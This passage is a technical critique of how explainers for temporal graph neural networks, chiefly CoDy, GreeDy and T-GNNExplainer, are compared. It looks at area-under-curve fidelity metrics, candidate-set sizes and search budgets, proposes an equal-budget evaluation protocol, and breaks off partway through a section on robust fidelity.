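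The published areas have only two decimal places, so rounding could explain why neither result is exactly 16%. The researchers probably used the mean of ratios, because it reproduces seven other average percentages in the paper, including the 485% and 36.7% for the selection policies. This method gives more weight to settings where the baseline is low. For example, an increase of 0.04 on correct Wikipedia predictions counts as a 33% gain, while an increase of 0.06 on incorrect forum predictions counts as 21%.

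The average also depends heavily on one dataset. Without the two Wikipedia columns, the mean of ratios falls to 6%. More than half of the total increase in area comes from incorrect predictions on Wikipedia, where CoDy scored 0.50 and GreeDy 0.37.

A further problem is that GreeDy's Wikipedia results are identical for TGN and TGAT to two decimal places. All 32 pairs of numbers match, across four policies, correct and incorrect predictions, and four metrics (fid+, fid−, sparsity and the characterization score). GreeDy's results on the other two datasets differ between the models, as do CoDy's and T-GNNExplainer's on Wikipedia. The paper does not comment on the match. The 16% gain depends largely on GreeDy's Wikipedia results, and it is unclear whether they are right for either model until someone reruns GreeDy there with both.

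The other TGAT results don't show a clear lead for CoDy. With the spatio-temporal policy, the fid+ scores were:

| TGAT predictions | GreeDy | CoDy |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, correct | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Messages, incorrect | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Forums, correct | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Forums, incorrect | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The averages are 0.385 and 0.390. Gomm and colleagues suspect that CoDy's settings were suboptimal, and their sensitivity tests support this. At least one TGAT figure also conflicts with the others. GreeDy's fid+ of 0.38 and fid− of 0.32 on correct message predictions would give a characterization score of 0.35, but the table lists 0.48.

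CoDy may still be the better search method. On TGN it improves on GreeDy in most settings, and it does reasonably well even with random ordering, although it makes several times as many calls to the target model. But a typical gain of 16% is not well supported. In the data without repeated numbers, the gain appears to be smaller for TGN and roughly zero for TGAT.

### How explanation size reverses a ranking

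AUFSC− measures sufficiency, which is what factual explainers aim for. The next table compares T-GNNExplainer with spatio-temporal CoDy on TGN's correct predictions.

| Dataset | T-GNNExplainer fid− | Sparsity | AUFSC− | CoDy fid− | Sparsity | AUFSC− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Forums | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

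On the messages dataset, T-GNNExplainer has the highest fid− of all the explainers in the study, ten points above CoDy, but the area under its curve is 22 points lower than CoDy's. Its explanations contain 43% of the candidate events on average, compared with 6% for CoDy, and the discount for size takes 0.37 off its score and 0.05 off CoDy's.

The reversal depends on how heavily the measure penalizes size. T-GNNExplainer would be ahead again if the discount were less than about a third as large. Someone who wants to reproduce as many predictions as possible would prefer T-GNNExplainer here, while someone who can examine only a few events would prefer CoDy.

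The comparison also depends on how many candidate events each method has. If every prediction has enough history to fill the candidate sets, and each method's sparsity is relative to its own set, then 43% of T-GNNExplainer's 30 candidates is about 13 events and 6% of CoDy's 64 is about 4. CoDy's explanations are still much smaller, but the ratio is closer to three than to seven. If T-GNNExplainer's events were counted as a share of 64, its successful explanations would have an average size of about 0.21 and its AUFSC− would be about 0.65, which would shrink CoDy's lead from 0.22 to 0.02. Most of the gap in area may therefore come from the different denominators.

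The results for the other two datasets are more robust. On the forums, CoDy preserves more predictions with smaller explanations, whether size is measured as a share of the candidates or as a number of events (about 5 compared with 9, under the same assumptions). On Wikipedia, the two methods preserve about the same share of predictions, and CoDy again uses roughly half as many events. T-GNNExplainer would not be clearly ahead on either dataset, however much weight size were given. Part of its disadvantage could come from its implementation, which approximates the target model's outputs during the search.

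The factual explainers also rank differently by fid− than by area. On correct Wikipedia predictions, T-GNNExplainer has a slightly higher fid− than PGExplainer (0.90 against 0.87) but a smaller area (0.61 against 0.67). On incorrect message predictions, T-GNNExplainer again has a higher fid− (0.83 against 0.76) and a smaller area (0.53 against 0.61).

CoDy's sufficiency on correct predictions mostly reflects its fallback explanations. On Wikipedia, the spatio-temporal version found a counterfactual for only 18% of correct predictions, and the other 82% of its explanations were fallbacks. Its fid− was 0.91, so even if every counterfactual preserved the label when kept alone, fallbacks must account for at least 73 of those 91 percentage points. This suggests that the events with the most influence on the logit are often sufficient, even when removing them doesn't flip the label. It is much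 weaker evidence on whether true counterfactuals are sufficient.

### What the preprint showed without areas

Qu and colleagues' preprint reported fidelity and sparsity in separate columns. Its fidelity and sparsity figures for TGN are the same as those in the 2025 paper, which added PGExplainer, the areas and the TGAT results. In the preprint's table, T-GNNExplainer preserves more of the correct message predictions, but CoDy's explanations are far smaller, so readers have to decide which matters more. The area combines fidelity and sparsity into one score with a fixed weight.

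Qu and colleagues also warn against judging explanations by size alone. GreeDy with the random policy produced some of the smallest explanations, but these rarely flipped a prediction. They therefore looked for high fid+ with low sparsity, and plotted the cumulative curves in an appendix.

The preprint's formula for fid− contains an error. The printed formula gives the share of predictions that change when only the explanation is kept, although the text treats higher values as better. The 2025 paper corrects the formula and keeps the same numbers. The main reported result also changed, from a success rate up to 59% higher in the preprint to the 2025 paper's average gain of 16% in AUFSC+.

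### Why nearly empty explanations can look sufficient

On incorrect predictions, the largest AUFSC− values belong to GreeDy, and its random version is at or near the top on every dataset.

| Incorrect predictions, TGN | Messages | Forums | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreeDy, random: AUFSC− | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| CoDy, range over four policies: AUFSC− | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
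| T-GNNExplainer: AUFSC− | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| GreeDy, random: AUFSC+ | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| GreeDy, random: sparsity | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A sparsity of 0.02 is about one event out of 64. Removing that event almost never changes the predicted label, but keeping only that event almost always preserves it. A single event chosen from a random handful is unlikely to be the basis for more than 90% of these predictions.

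A likelier reason is that the model makes the same prediction when it has almost no history. A temporal graph neural network given no earlier interactions between two nodes may well predict that they won't interact. If most of the incorrect predictions are missed links, where the model predicted no interaction but one happened, a nearly empty history would reproduce most of them. GreeDy's much lower scores on correct predictions fit this explanation, since many of those should be predictions that an interaction will happen. With the random policy, its AUFSC− on correct predictions was 0.33 on messages, 0.27 on forums and 0.53 on Wikipedia. Gomm and colleagues don't say how many of the incorrect predictions were missed links, so this remains a hypothesis.

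An empty-explanation baseline would test it. The evaluator runs the model once for each prediction with no candidate events and records the share e of predictions whose label stays the same. An explainer that always returned the empty set would have an AUFSC− of e and an AUFSC+ of zero. If e were 0.95 for the incorrect message predictions, for example, CoDy's 0.92 would be worse than returning nothing, but if e were 0.50, it would be a strong result.

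GreeDy's random version can't replace this baseline because it is only partly random. It draws up to ten events at random and selects the one whose removal shifts the logit most. For a "no" prediction, that event supports "no", so keeping it could help preserve the label. The method can also return an empty set if no event in the first round shifts the logit in the right direction. Comparing the method's score with e would show how much its single event contributes.

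The empty baseline would show what the model does without evidence, but a random baseline of matching size would also be useful for showing whether the choice of events matters. For each prediction, the evaluator could draw as many events at random as the explainer chose. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar check on static graphs in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. They gave the edges random importance scores and compared fidelity when every explainer kept 40% or 30% of the input. Most explainers did better than the random scores, but DeepLIFT did worse on two synthetic datasets.

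The area does protect against the opposite extreme, an explanation that contains the whole graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that such an explanation has trivially optimal fidelity, but it adds nothing to the area under a cumulative curve. The same penalty on size gives the empty set the greatest possible advantage.

Requiring necessity as well as sufficiency exposes nearly empty explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves a related result for static graphs. For some tasks, a very small explanation, even a single edge, can have no faithfulness when faithfulness requires both properties. For example, if a model answers "yes" to any graph that contains an edge, one edge is sufficient to preserve the answer. But that edge isn't necessary in a graph with other edges, because the model still answers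 "yes" when it is deleted.

The characterization score, which combines fid+ and fid−, also differs between the methods. On incorrect predictions, GreeDy's random version scores between 0.12 and 0.19, while CoDy with the event-impact policy scores between 0.57 and 0.68. CoDy's advantage on these predictions comes from its necessity scores.

This also weakens the claim in Qu and colleagues' preprint that the high fid− scores on incorrect predictions are a sign that counterfactual explanations are inherently sufficient for those predictions. GreeDy's random version flipped only 7% to 11% of them, so few of its explanations were counterfactuals, but its fid− was still between 0.93 and 0.99. The high scores evidently don't come from the explanations being counterfactual.

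The results on correct predictions are better evidence that CoDy finds sufficient events. On these predictions, its spatio-temporal version has an AUFSC− of 0.67, 0.63 and 0.84 on the three datasets, well above the 0.33, 0.27 and 0.53 of GreeDy's random version. CoDy's explanations are somewhat larger, at 6% to 8% of the candidates compared with 2% to 4% for GreeDy's random version, so a random baseline of the same size would make the comparison more reliable.

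### The AUFSC table for ST-TGExplainer

Chen and colleagues later used AUFSC to compare CoDy with ST-TGExplainer, their model that explains its own predictions, on the Wikipedia data and the student messages. The next table shows some of their figures beside those of Gomm and colleagues.

| Area and predictions | PGExplainer, both papers | T-GNNExplainer, both papers | CoDy event-impact, Gomm and colleagues | CoDy, Chen and colleagues | ST-TGExplainer, Chen and colleagues |
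|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUFSC+, Wikipedia, correct | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AUFSC+, Wikipedia, incorrect | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AUFSC+, messages, correct | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| AUFSC+, messages, incorrect | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AUFSC−, Wikipedia, correct | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| AUFSC−, Wikipedia, incorrect | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
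| AUFSC−, messages, correct | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| AUFSC−, messages, incorrect | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

All sixteen figures for PGExplainer and T-GNNExplainer match across the two papers, although one paper names TGN as the target model and the other names GraphMixer. The newer paper doesn't explain the match. Its figures for these two factual explainers therefore can't count as a second test of them or as evidence that the earlier results carry over to another target model.

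The two sets of CoDy figures are mostly similar but differ sharply on incorrect Wikipedia predictions. For these, CoDy's AUFSC+ is 0.21 in the newer paper and between 0.41 and 0.52 in the older one, depending on the policy. Chen and colleagues don't state which policy they used. ST-TGExplainer's lead on these predictions, 0.24 against 0.21, depends on the lower figure. A different target model could explain the drop, but then the newer paper would be comparing explanations of different models' predictions.

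ST-TGExplainer's clearest lead is in AUFSC− on correct message predictions, where it scores 0.86 and CoDy scores 0.65. This score depends heavily on how its explanations were cut to size. A cumulative area of 0.86 is possible only if the successful explanations contain at most 14% of the candidates on average. However, one term of the training objective pulls the probability of including each event towards 0.7. Unless the rest of the training overrides that pull, the model's own selections would be much larger than 14%. The evaluators may therefore have kept only the highest-ranked events or used a swept curve. In either case, ST-TGExplainer did not choose its own size as CoDy did.

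## Experiments on search budget and candidate-set size

In the CoDy comparison, the explainers had different numbers of candidate events and different search budgets. Gomm and colleagues let CoDy choose from up to 64 events and run up to 300 search iterations per prediction. T-GNNExplainer had 30 events and 500 iterations, following its original specifications. GreeDy had the same 64 events as CoDy but no fixed number of iterations, since it tests up to ten events per round and stops when it succeeds or can make no further progress. These settings affect both fidelity and explanation size, so they may partly explain a difference in area under the curve.

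### How often each explainer runs the target model

Iterations mean different things in different searches, so calls to the target model are a better unit of budget. CoDy spent 98% of its time on these calls, and GreeDy spent almost all of it. The average number of calls per explanation, with TGN as the target model, was:

| Predictions explained | GreeDy, random | GreeDy, spatio-temporal | GreeDy, event-impact | CoDy, spatio-temporal | CoDy, event-impact |
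|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, correct | 27 | 58 | 100 | 288 | 347 |
| Messages, incorrect | 23 | 29 | 79 | 245 | 292 |
| Forums, correct | 25 | 38 | 88 | 261 | 312 |
| Forums, incorrect | 22 | 35 | 78 | 256 | 306 |
| Wikipedia, correct | 23 | 39 | 80 | 285 | 340 |
| Wikipedia, incorrect | 19 | 22 | 69 | 236 | 273 |

With the spatio-temporal policy, CoDy makes 5 to 11 times as many calls as GreeDy. GreeDy makes few calls because of its stopping rule. At ten tests per round, its 22 to 58 calls amount to about two to six rounds.

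CoDy's averages are mostly below 300 calls plus the calls its policy needs, because some searches end early. If removing a single event flips the prediction, no smaller explanation exists, and CoDy has only the other single events left to test. If such a search takes 64 calls and every other search takes 300, the average of 236 on incorrect Wikipedia predictions would mean that about 27% of the searches ended early.

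More calls don't always flip more predictions. The event-impact policy removes every candidate once before the search begins, so it needs more calls than GreeDy's other policies. GreeDy nevertheless flipped fewer predictions with it than with the spatio-temporal policy in all six settings. On correct message predictions, for example, GreeDy flipped 11% with the event-impact policy, using 100 calls, and 20% with the spatio-temporal policy, using 58.

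Gomm and colleagues give no call counts for the factual explainers. PGExplainer doesn't call the target model directly when it explains a prediction, and T-GNNExplainer uses an approximation of the model during its search, so its calls aren't equivalent to CoDy's. Running times are an imperfect substitute because they depend on hardware and code. Sussek and Heindorf measured about 110 seconds per explanation for T-GNNExplainer on Wikipedia, four times the 27 seconds that *TempME* reports for the same explainer and dataset.

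### What the candidate set changes

The candidate set limits which explanations an explainer can find. Suppose a student has posted on a forum every day, and the model keeps predicting another post until the 40 most recent posts are removed. An explainer with 30 candidates cannot flip this prediction, however long it searches, but one with 64 can. If the 30 candidates are the most recent of the 64, a complete search of the larger set will always explain at least as many predictions as a search of the smaller one.

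The number of candidates is also the denominator of sparsity. An explanation of six events has a size of 0.20 with 30 candidates and 0.094 with 64. Under the cumulative curve, a successful explanation of k events out of m candidates earns 1 − k/m, so these six events earn 0.80 with 30 candidates and 0.906 with 64. An evaluator could raise every explainer's area by adding old, irrelevant events to the candidate sets, without changing any explanation. With very large candidate sets, the area would almost equal raw fidelity.

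The third effect is on the difficulty of the search, since the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Pairs | Triples | Share of pairs that 300 tests can cover after testing every single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 100% |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 62% |
| 48 | 1,128 | 17,296 | 22% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 41,664 | 12% |
| 96 | 4,560 | 142,880 | 4% |

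In practice, CoDy doesn't test all the pairs before it tries larger sets, but the table shows how much it depends on good guidance. A search with 30 candidates could test every event and every pair in 465 calls, which is within T-GNNExplainer's 500 iterations. With 64 candidates, the same tests would take 2,080 calls, about seven times CoDy's usual number. CoDy therefore had more possible explanations to find and a larger denominator, which both raise its score, but also a harder search, which lowers it.

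### Which denominator applies to T-GNNExplainer

It is unclear whether T-GNNExplainer's published sizes are shares of its own 30 candidates or of CoDy's 64. The paper's formula divides by the size of the "full set of candidate events", but the paper doesn't mention the different limits there. The instructions in Gomm and colleagues' code repository explain how to add both kinds of fidelity to T-GNNExplainer's results but don't give the denominator either.

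The published numbers make 30 the more likely denominator for T-GNNExplainer's sparsity. On correct message predictions, CoDy made about 59 more calls with the event-impact policy than with the others. That policy adds at most one call per candidate, so most of these predictions must have had close to 64 candidates. T-GNNExplainer's average sparsity on them was 0.43, which would be about 13 events as a share of 30 candidates, or about 25 as a share of 59. Since 25 would be nearly all of the 30 events it could choose from, 13 is more plausible for a method that looks for concise explanations, but only the evaluation code or the raw results could settle the question.

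The choice of denominator has little effect on most of the comparison with CoDy. T-GNNExplainer's AUFSC+ can't exceed its fid+ under any denominator, and its fid+ is below spatio-temporal CoDy's AUFSC+ in all six settings for TGN. For sufficiency, T-GNNExplainer's fid− is likewise below CoDy's AUFSC− in four of the six settings. It is higher for correct predictions on messages and Wikipedia, so the denominator could affect which method scores higher there.

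If the published sizes are shares of 30, converting them to shares of 64 would raise T-GNNExplainer's AUFSC− on correct Wikipedia predictions from 0.61 to about 0.76, still below CoDy's 0.84. On correct message predictions, the conversion would nearly eliminate the difference between the two methods, as the previous section showed. This is the only setting where the choice of denominator could affect whether the methods clearly differ.

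### CoDy with up to 1,200 iterations

Gomm and colleagues also raised CoDy's limit from 300 to 1,200 iterations to see whether it would overtake GreeDy where GreeDy had been ahead. They describe this setting as correct predictions on Wikipedia, but in their main results, with the spatio-temporal policy, CoDy flipped 18% of those predictions and GreeDy only 14%. GreeDy leads all versions of CoDy only for correct predictions on the forums, by 46% to 44%. Elsewhere in the appendix, they also say that the iteration test concerns the forums.

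The test results also fit the forum data. CoDy needed close to 1,000 iterations to overtake GreeDy with the spatio-temporal policy and close to 1,200 with the temporal policy, but fewer with the other two. In the main results for the forums, CoDy trails GreeDy only with the spatio-temporal and temporal policies. On Wikipedia, CoDy is already ahead with all four policies at 300 iterations, so it would not have needed close to 1,000 to overtake GreeDy. The researchers almost certainly used the forum data, although the plot's caption names Wikipedia.

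If so, GreeDy reached a fid+ of 0.46 with an average of 38 calls, and CoDy needed about 26 times as many calls to do better. On this dataset, GreeDy would be slightly better with a budget of 300 calls per prediction and CoDy would be better with 1,200, so a comparison at a single budget would show only one of these results.

Gomm and colleagues think CoDy's slow progress suggests that it needs a different balance between exploring new branches and exploiting promising ones. They also note that CoDy could find the smallest counterfactual with unlimited iterations. So could any search that eventually tests every subset, but 64 candidates have far too many subsets to test, so this guarantee is little help in choosing an explainer.

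### CoDy with 48, 64 and 96 candidates

In a separate test, Gomm and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the balance between exploration and exploitation. They used the spatio-temporal policy to explain TGAT's correct message predictions, a setting where CoDy had done worse than GreeDy.

CoDy did better with 96 candidates than with 64 and worse with 48, although the number of iterations stayed the same. A set of 96 has more than twice as many pairs as a set of 64, so the benefit of having more events to choose from must have outweighed the harder search. Gomm and colleagues conclude that some explanations require events beyond the 64 most recent.

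These results appear only as curves of fid+ against sparsity, which is the explanation's size divided by the number of candidates. An explanation of six events has a sparsity of 0.125 with 48 candidates, 0.094 with 64 and 0.0625 with 96, so a larger candidate set moves the same explanations to the left and makes the curve rise earlier. The curve's height at a sparsity of 1 is unaffected, because it counts every successful explanation regardless of size. An improvement there is evidence that CoDy found more counterfactuals, while an improvement only at low sparsity values might be due to the larger denominator.

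Placing more weight on exploitation also helped. The researchers tried setting this weight, α, to 1/2 and 3/4 as well as the default of 2/3. The paper describes the default as favoring exploration, but α is the weight on exploitation in its formula, so anyone reproducing the results should follow the formula.

The researchers chose CoDy's original settings by informed guesswork, so these tests suggest it could do better than in the main results. They didn't report matching tests for GreeDy, which might also benefit from 96 candidates or testing more than ten events per round. The results therefore can't show that a tuned CoDy would beat a tuned GreeDy. They also cover only one dataset, target model and selection policy.

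### The 20-event limit in T-GNNExplainer

T-GNNExplainer had a different candidate limit in the experiments by Sussek and Heindorf. The code they used, from a 2024 reproduction of the method, searches among only 20 random events per prediction and keeps all the others in the explanation. The limit doesn't apply to TempME or the two Shapley-based explainers, which can rank the other events too.

If a prediction has n events in its history, T-GNNExplainer's smallest possible explanation contains n − 20 of them, a share of (n − 20)/n. The flat part of its curve, which extends to a sparsity of about 0.8, corresponds to a history of about 100 events. With 400 events, even the smallest explanation would contain 95% of the history.

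Gomm and colleagues instead define an explanation as containing only events that the explainer selected. Suppose T-GNNExplainer selects 5 of its 20 candidates from a history of 100 events. The explanation's size is 5/20 = 0.25 if the other 80 events are left out and 85/100 = 0.85 if they are kept in. The model also receives different inputs in the two cases. The larger explanation is likely to preserve the prediction because it contains most of the history, but it can't show which of those 80 events mattered.

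Leaving the other events out would create a different problem when the candidates are random, because the important events may not be among them. If a prediction depends on three particular events out of 100, the chance that 20 random candidates include all three is only 0.7%. Choosing recent events near the target makes more sense if those events are usually the important ones, but any fixed rule can miss some that matter.

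*[Re] Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework* (Hamar, Krastev and colleagues, 2024) also reproduced T-GNNExplainer and studied how two of its settings affect the trade-off between running time and fidelity. The main experiments in the paper's code repository, by m-krastev, also use a limit of 20 candidate events, with additional runs at 5, 10 and 25. Five candidates have only 32 subsets and ten have 1,024, so a complete search is easy at those limits, whereas 20 candidates have about a million.

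The repository also shows how much guidance matters when the number of candidates is fixed. It compares three navigators, the component that tells T-GNNExplainer which events to try first. PGNavigator is adapted from PGExplainer, MLPNavigator follows the description in the original paper, and DotProductNavigator compares the target model's internal representations of events. Each cell gives the best fidelity at any size, followed by the area:

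| Navigator | TGAT, Wikipedia | TGAT, Reddit | TGN, Wikipedia | TGN, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGNavigator | 1.155; 0.842 | 0.789; 0.720 | 1.821; 1.467 | 2.825; 1.770 |
| MLPNavigator | 1.182; 0.777 | 0.795; 0.605 | 1.908; 1.494 | 2.494; 0.820 |
| DotProductNavigator | 0.987; 0.469 | 0.783; 0.713 | 1.301; 0.398 | 2.945; 0.654 |

For TGN on Reddit, DotProductNavigator has the highest peak but the smallest area, little more than a third of PGNavigator's. All three searches found a high-fidelity explanation at some size, but PGNavigator's explanations were better on average across sizes. Guidance can therefore change the area considerably even when it has little effect on the best result.

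### Guided and exhaustive search

A low success rate can mean that the search missed explanations or that the candidate set didn't contain any. We can't tell which from Gomm and colleagues' results. For example, CoDy flipped 18% of correct Wikipedia predictions, which would be excellent if only 20% could be flipped using the 64 candidates but poor if 60% could.

Yu and Ha separate the two by comparing a guided search with an exhaustive one. Their task is somewhat different, since the explainer can insert as well as delete past events and has to make the model select a particular alternative. For each case, they fixed a set of at most 32 candidate edits for the interaction datasets and 16 for the two political-event datasets (ICEWS14 and ICEWS18). The exhaustive search tested every edit and every compatible pair. The guided search used information about how the model reached its prediction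 to choose which of these to test.

| Dataset | Success, exhaustive | Success, guided | Share of solvable cases that the guided search solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25.3% | 22.7% | 89.5% |
| Reddit | 38.7% | 36.0% | 93.1% |
| MOOC | 79.3% | 69.7% | 87.8% |
| LastFM | 66.3% | 55.3% | 83.4% |
| ICEWS14 | 71.2% | 69.7% | 97.9% |
| ICEWS18 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 100.0% |

The guided search solved most of the solvable cases while examining about 91% fewer combinations on the first four datasets and 83% fewer on the last two. Its success rate was three times as high on MOOC as on Wikipedia, but it solved similar shares of the solvable cases on both. The gap is therefore almost entirely due to how many cases the candidate edits could solve, and a better search could raise the success rate on Wikipedia by only 2.6 percentage points.

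The guided search also found the smallest solution in nearly every case it solved. The exceptions were two cases on MOOC and eight on LastFM, where it used two edits when one was enough. These larger solutions would hardly affect a cumulative area. If size were the number of edits divided by 32, the eight on LastFM would lower the area by less than 0.001, while the 33 cases the search failed to solve would lower it by about 0.1.

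The exhaustive search covers only one or two edits from a fixed set, so it would miss a solution that requires three edits or an edit outside the set. The results also don't measure how well CoDy searches, since CoDy uses no information from inside the target model and can remove more than two events. The same kind of test would work for CoDy, however. Testing every event and every pair of events would take up to 2,080 calls per prediction, which is feasible for a sample of predictions, and would show how many of the smallest counterfactuals CoDy misses.

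In another experiment, Yu and Ha changed only how the search proposed candidate edits. One method used information about how the model reached its prediction, and the other generated new endpoints and times without it. On LastFM, the first method succeeded more often with limits of 8, 16 and 32 candidates. At 32, it succeeded in 50.3% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the second. With a limit of 4, it succeeded less often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 10.3%. A ranking at one candidate limit may therefore not hold at another, even when the rest of the search is the same.

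### Fewer calls and less time

Yu and Ha also compared their guided search with a greedy search over the same candidate edits, which tests every edit before combining the best ones. On LastFM, the guided search succeeded in 57.0% of cases and the greedy search in 66.6%, but the guided search ran the model 75% fewer times. The choice between them depends on whether the higher success rate is worth the extra runs.

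Searching more can also help very little. On the political event data, when Yu and Ha doubled the number of edits their search could combine from 8 to 16, the success rate rose by 0.3 percentage points and the number of evaluations roughly tripled.

The savings in time were smaller than the savings in calls. On Wikipedia, the guided search made 76% fewer calls to the target model, but the average time fell only from 1.254 to 0.590 seconds. Part of the remaining time went into extracting information from the model and constructing edits. Comparing methods at an equal number of calls is therefore a good way to judge how efficiently they use the model, but someone choosing a method for practical use also needs to know the total time.

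Explainers that need training complicate the count further. Sussek and Heindorf report that TempME takes about 1.1 seconds per explanation on Wikipedia, but only after several hours of preprocessing and the training of a separate network. Their Event Explainer takes about 1.8 seconds and needs no training. If TempME's preparation took three hours, its total time would fall below T-GNNExplainer's after about 100 explanations and below the Event Explainer's after about 15,000. TempME's average time per explanation, including preparation, therefore depends on how many predictions the user wants to explain.

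### The first counterfactual and the best one

GreeDy stops at the first counterfactual it finds, while CoDy uses the rest of its budget to look for a smaller one. Gomm and colleagues point out that CoDy would be substantially faster if it stopped sooner. They also suggest running GreeDy first and CoDy only if GreeDy fails. They report results for neither variant, so it is unknown how many of CoDy's 236 to 347 calls came after it had found a counterfactual.

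*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) describes XPlore, an explainer for static graphs that uses the target model's gradients to adjust a graph's edges and node features over a fixed number of steps, such as 50. XPlore saves the first graph that receives a different prediction and replaces it whenever it finds another that is at least as close to the original. Additional steps therefore never make the saved change larger. An evaluator could record the first and last saved graphs and the step at which each was found.

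A search that stops at its first success can return counterfactuals that are larger than necessary if it doesn't try small changes first. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) includes a baseline that tries every combination of up to two edge deletions and up to two additions until one changes the prediction. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, about the average in several of the paper's datasets, has roughly 12 million such combinations, 91% of which involve four edits. If the baseline tried them in random order, its first counterfactual would often contain four edits even when one was enough. Its success rate would still be a useful reference, because it would test every combination before giving up.

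The cumulative area barely distinguishes between small explanations. With 64 candidates, reducing an explanation from five events to three raises its credit by only 0.03. Reporting this area alone would therefore make the additional search look almost worthless.

### An equal-budget comparison

These results suggest a fairer way to compare explainers that choose their own size:

1. The evaluator builds one candidate set for each prediction and gives it to every explainer. Events outside the set stay in the history for fid+ and are absent for fid−.
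2. Each explainer may make the same number of calls to the target model, for example 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Preliminary tests of single events count towards the total.
3. At each budget, the evaluator records the explanation that the method would return if it had to stop there.
4. The evaluator reports fidelity, the number of events and their share of the candidates, and plots fidelity and area against the number of calls.
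5. The evaluator repeats the comparison with smaller and larger candidate sets.

Reporting the number of events matters even when all explainers use the same candidate sets, because predictions with short histories have smaller sets. Three events are 60% of a set of five but 5% of a set of 64, although a reader needs about the same effort to examine them.

For CoDy, fid+ and AUFSC+ can't fall as the budget grows, because CoDy replaces a counterfactual only with a smaller one or an equally small one with a larger effect. Fid− can fall, because CoDy's fallback explanation is the set with the largest effect so far, and a new set with a larger effect might be worse at preserving the prediction on its own. If fid− fell as the budget grew, it would show that the search was improving its objective while its explanations became less sufficient.

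The experiment must specify what GreeDy does with any calls left when it stops. Its curve could stay flat from that point, which would describe the published method accurately. For a stronger baseline, GreeDy could restart from a different first event and keep the smallest counterfactual from all its runs. With the spatio-temporal policy, an unchanged rerun would give the same result, because that policy always tries the same events in the same order. On correct forum predictions, CoDy's average of 261 calls would be enough for about seven runs of GreeDy. If CoDy still found more counterfactuals than these repeated runs, its lead would be much better evidence for tree search than the existing comparison.

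Calls also have to be comparable. XPlore uses gradients, which require an additional backward pass and access to the model's internal calculations. T-GNNExplainer calls an approximation that may require less compute and be less accurate than the target model. An evaluator could count each kind of call separately and report total time on the same hardware. The evaluator should also report training and preprocessing time separately, since that time is shared across all later explanations.

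Even with the same candidates and number of model calls as CoDy, T-GNNExplainer could do worse on fid+ because it searches for sufficient explanations rather than counterfactuals. Testing a version of it that uses the same tree search to look for counterfactuals would show how much of the gap comes from the objective.

### The case for authors' settings

One objection to this protocol is that each method should run with the settings its authors recommend. An explainer designed for 30 candidates may perform badly with 64, because the number of triples is ten times as large and its navigator may not be good enough to compensate. A comparison could then show only that the evaluator had configured it poorly. Most users rely on default settings, so results with those settings reflect what they can expect.

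This is a good reason to include the authors' settings, but they don't always provide a clear standard. Gomm and colleagues used 30 candidates for T-GNNExplainer. Sussek and Heindorf used code with a limit of 20, and Hamar and colleagues used the same limit in their main experiments. CoDy's developers also created GreeDy, so no independent group had chosen settings for that baseline. CoDy's own settings were guesses, and later tests found better ones.

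Running each method with its authors' settings shows which performs better as supplied, while giving the methods equal candidates and budgets shows which search makes better use of the same resources. If a method wins only with its own settings, its advantage may come from a larger candidate set or more calls, which a competitor could adopt without changing its search.

The evaluator can plot each method's fidelity against the number of calls and mark the point for its recommended settings on the same plot. If those settings include a different candidate set, the point will not lie on the method's curve, and its distance from the curve will show how much the candidate set matters. Tuning every method on a separate sample of predictions, with the same number of trials for each, would also address the concern that a shared configuration happens to suit one of them.

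## Tests of whether a larger area means a better explanation

Even with equal candidate sets and budgets, the areas are only as reliable as the fidelity scores used to compute them. An evaluator measures fidelity by running the target model on an altered input, and the output may change because of the alteration itself rather than the loss of important events.

### Inputs unlike the training data

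A model learns from complete histories. An input of only three events may be unlike anything in its training data, so its output can be close to arbitrary. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. When explanations are small, it is usually worse for fid− than for fid+, because measuring fid− requires deleting almost all of the history.

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) describes a model that classifies molecules as toxic or non-toxic. When the model received only the fragments that explain why certain molecules are toxic, it labeled the fragments non-toxic, and its internal representations of them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. A correct explanation can therefore fail the sufficiency test.

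*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* gives a mathematical example in which a graph is labeled "yes" if it contains a ring through all its nodes and has a minimum number of edges. The classifier follows this rule perfectly. Almost every graph in the data has enough edges, so in practice only the ring separates "yes" graphs from "no" graphs. But the ring alone has too few edges, so the classifier outputs "no" for it and fid− is 0.

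The paper treats this as a failure of fid−, but the score is arguably right, since the classifier does need the other edges. Whether it is a failure depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. The ring is a good answer for someone who wants to know what separates the graphs the model normally receives, but understanding how the model responds to any graph also requires knowing about the minimum.

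### Robust fidelity

The paper's remedy is to change less of the graph at a time. Let S(A, α) be a random selection from A that includes each edge with probability α, and let P(·) be the probability that the model gives to the true label. The robust measures are averages over the explained predictions:

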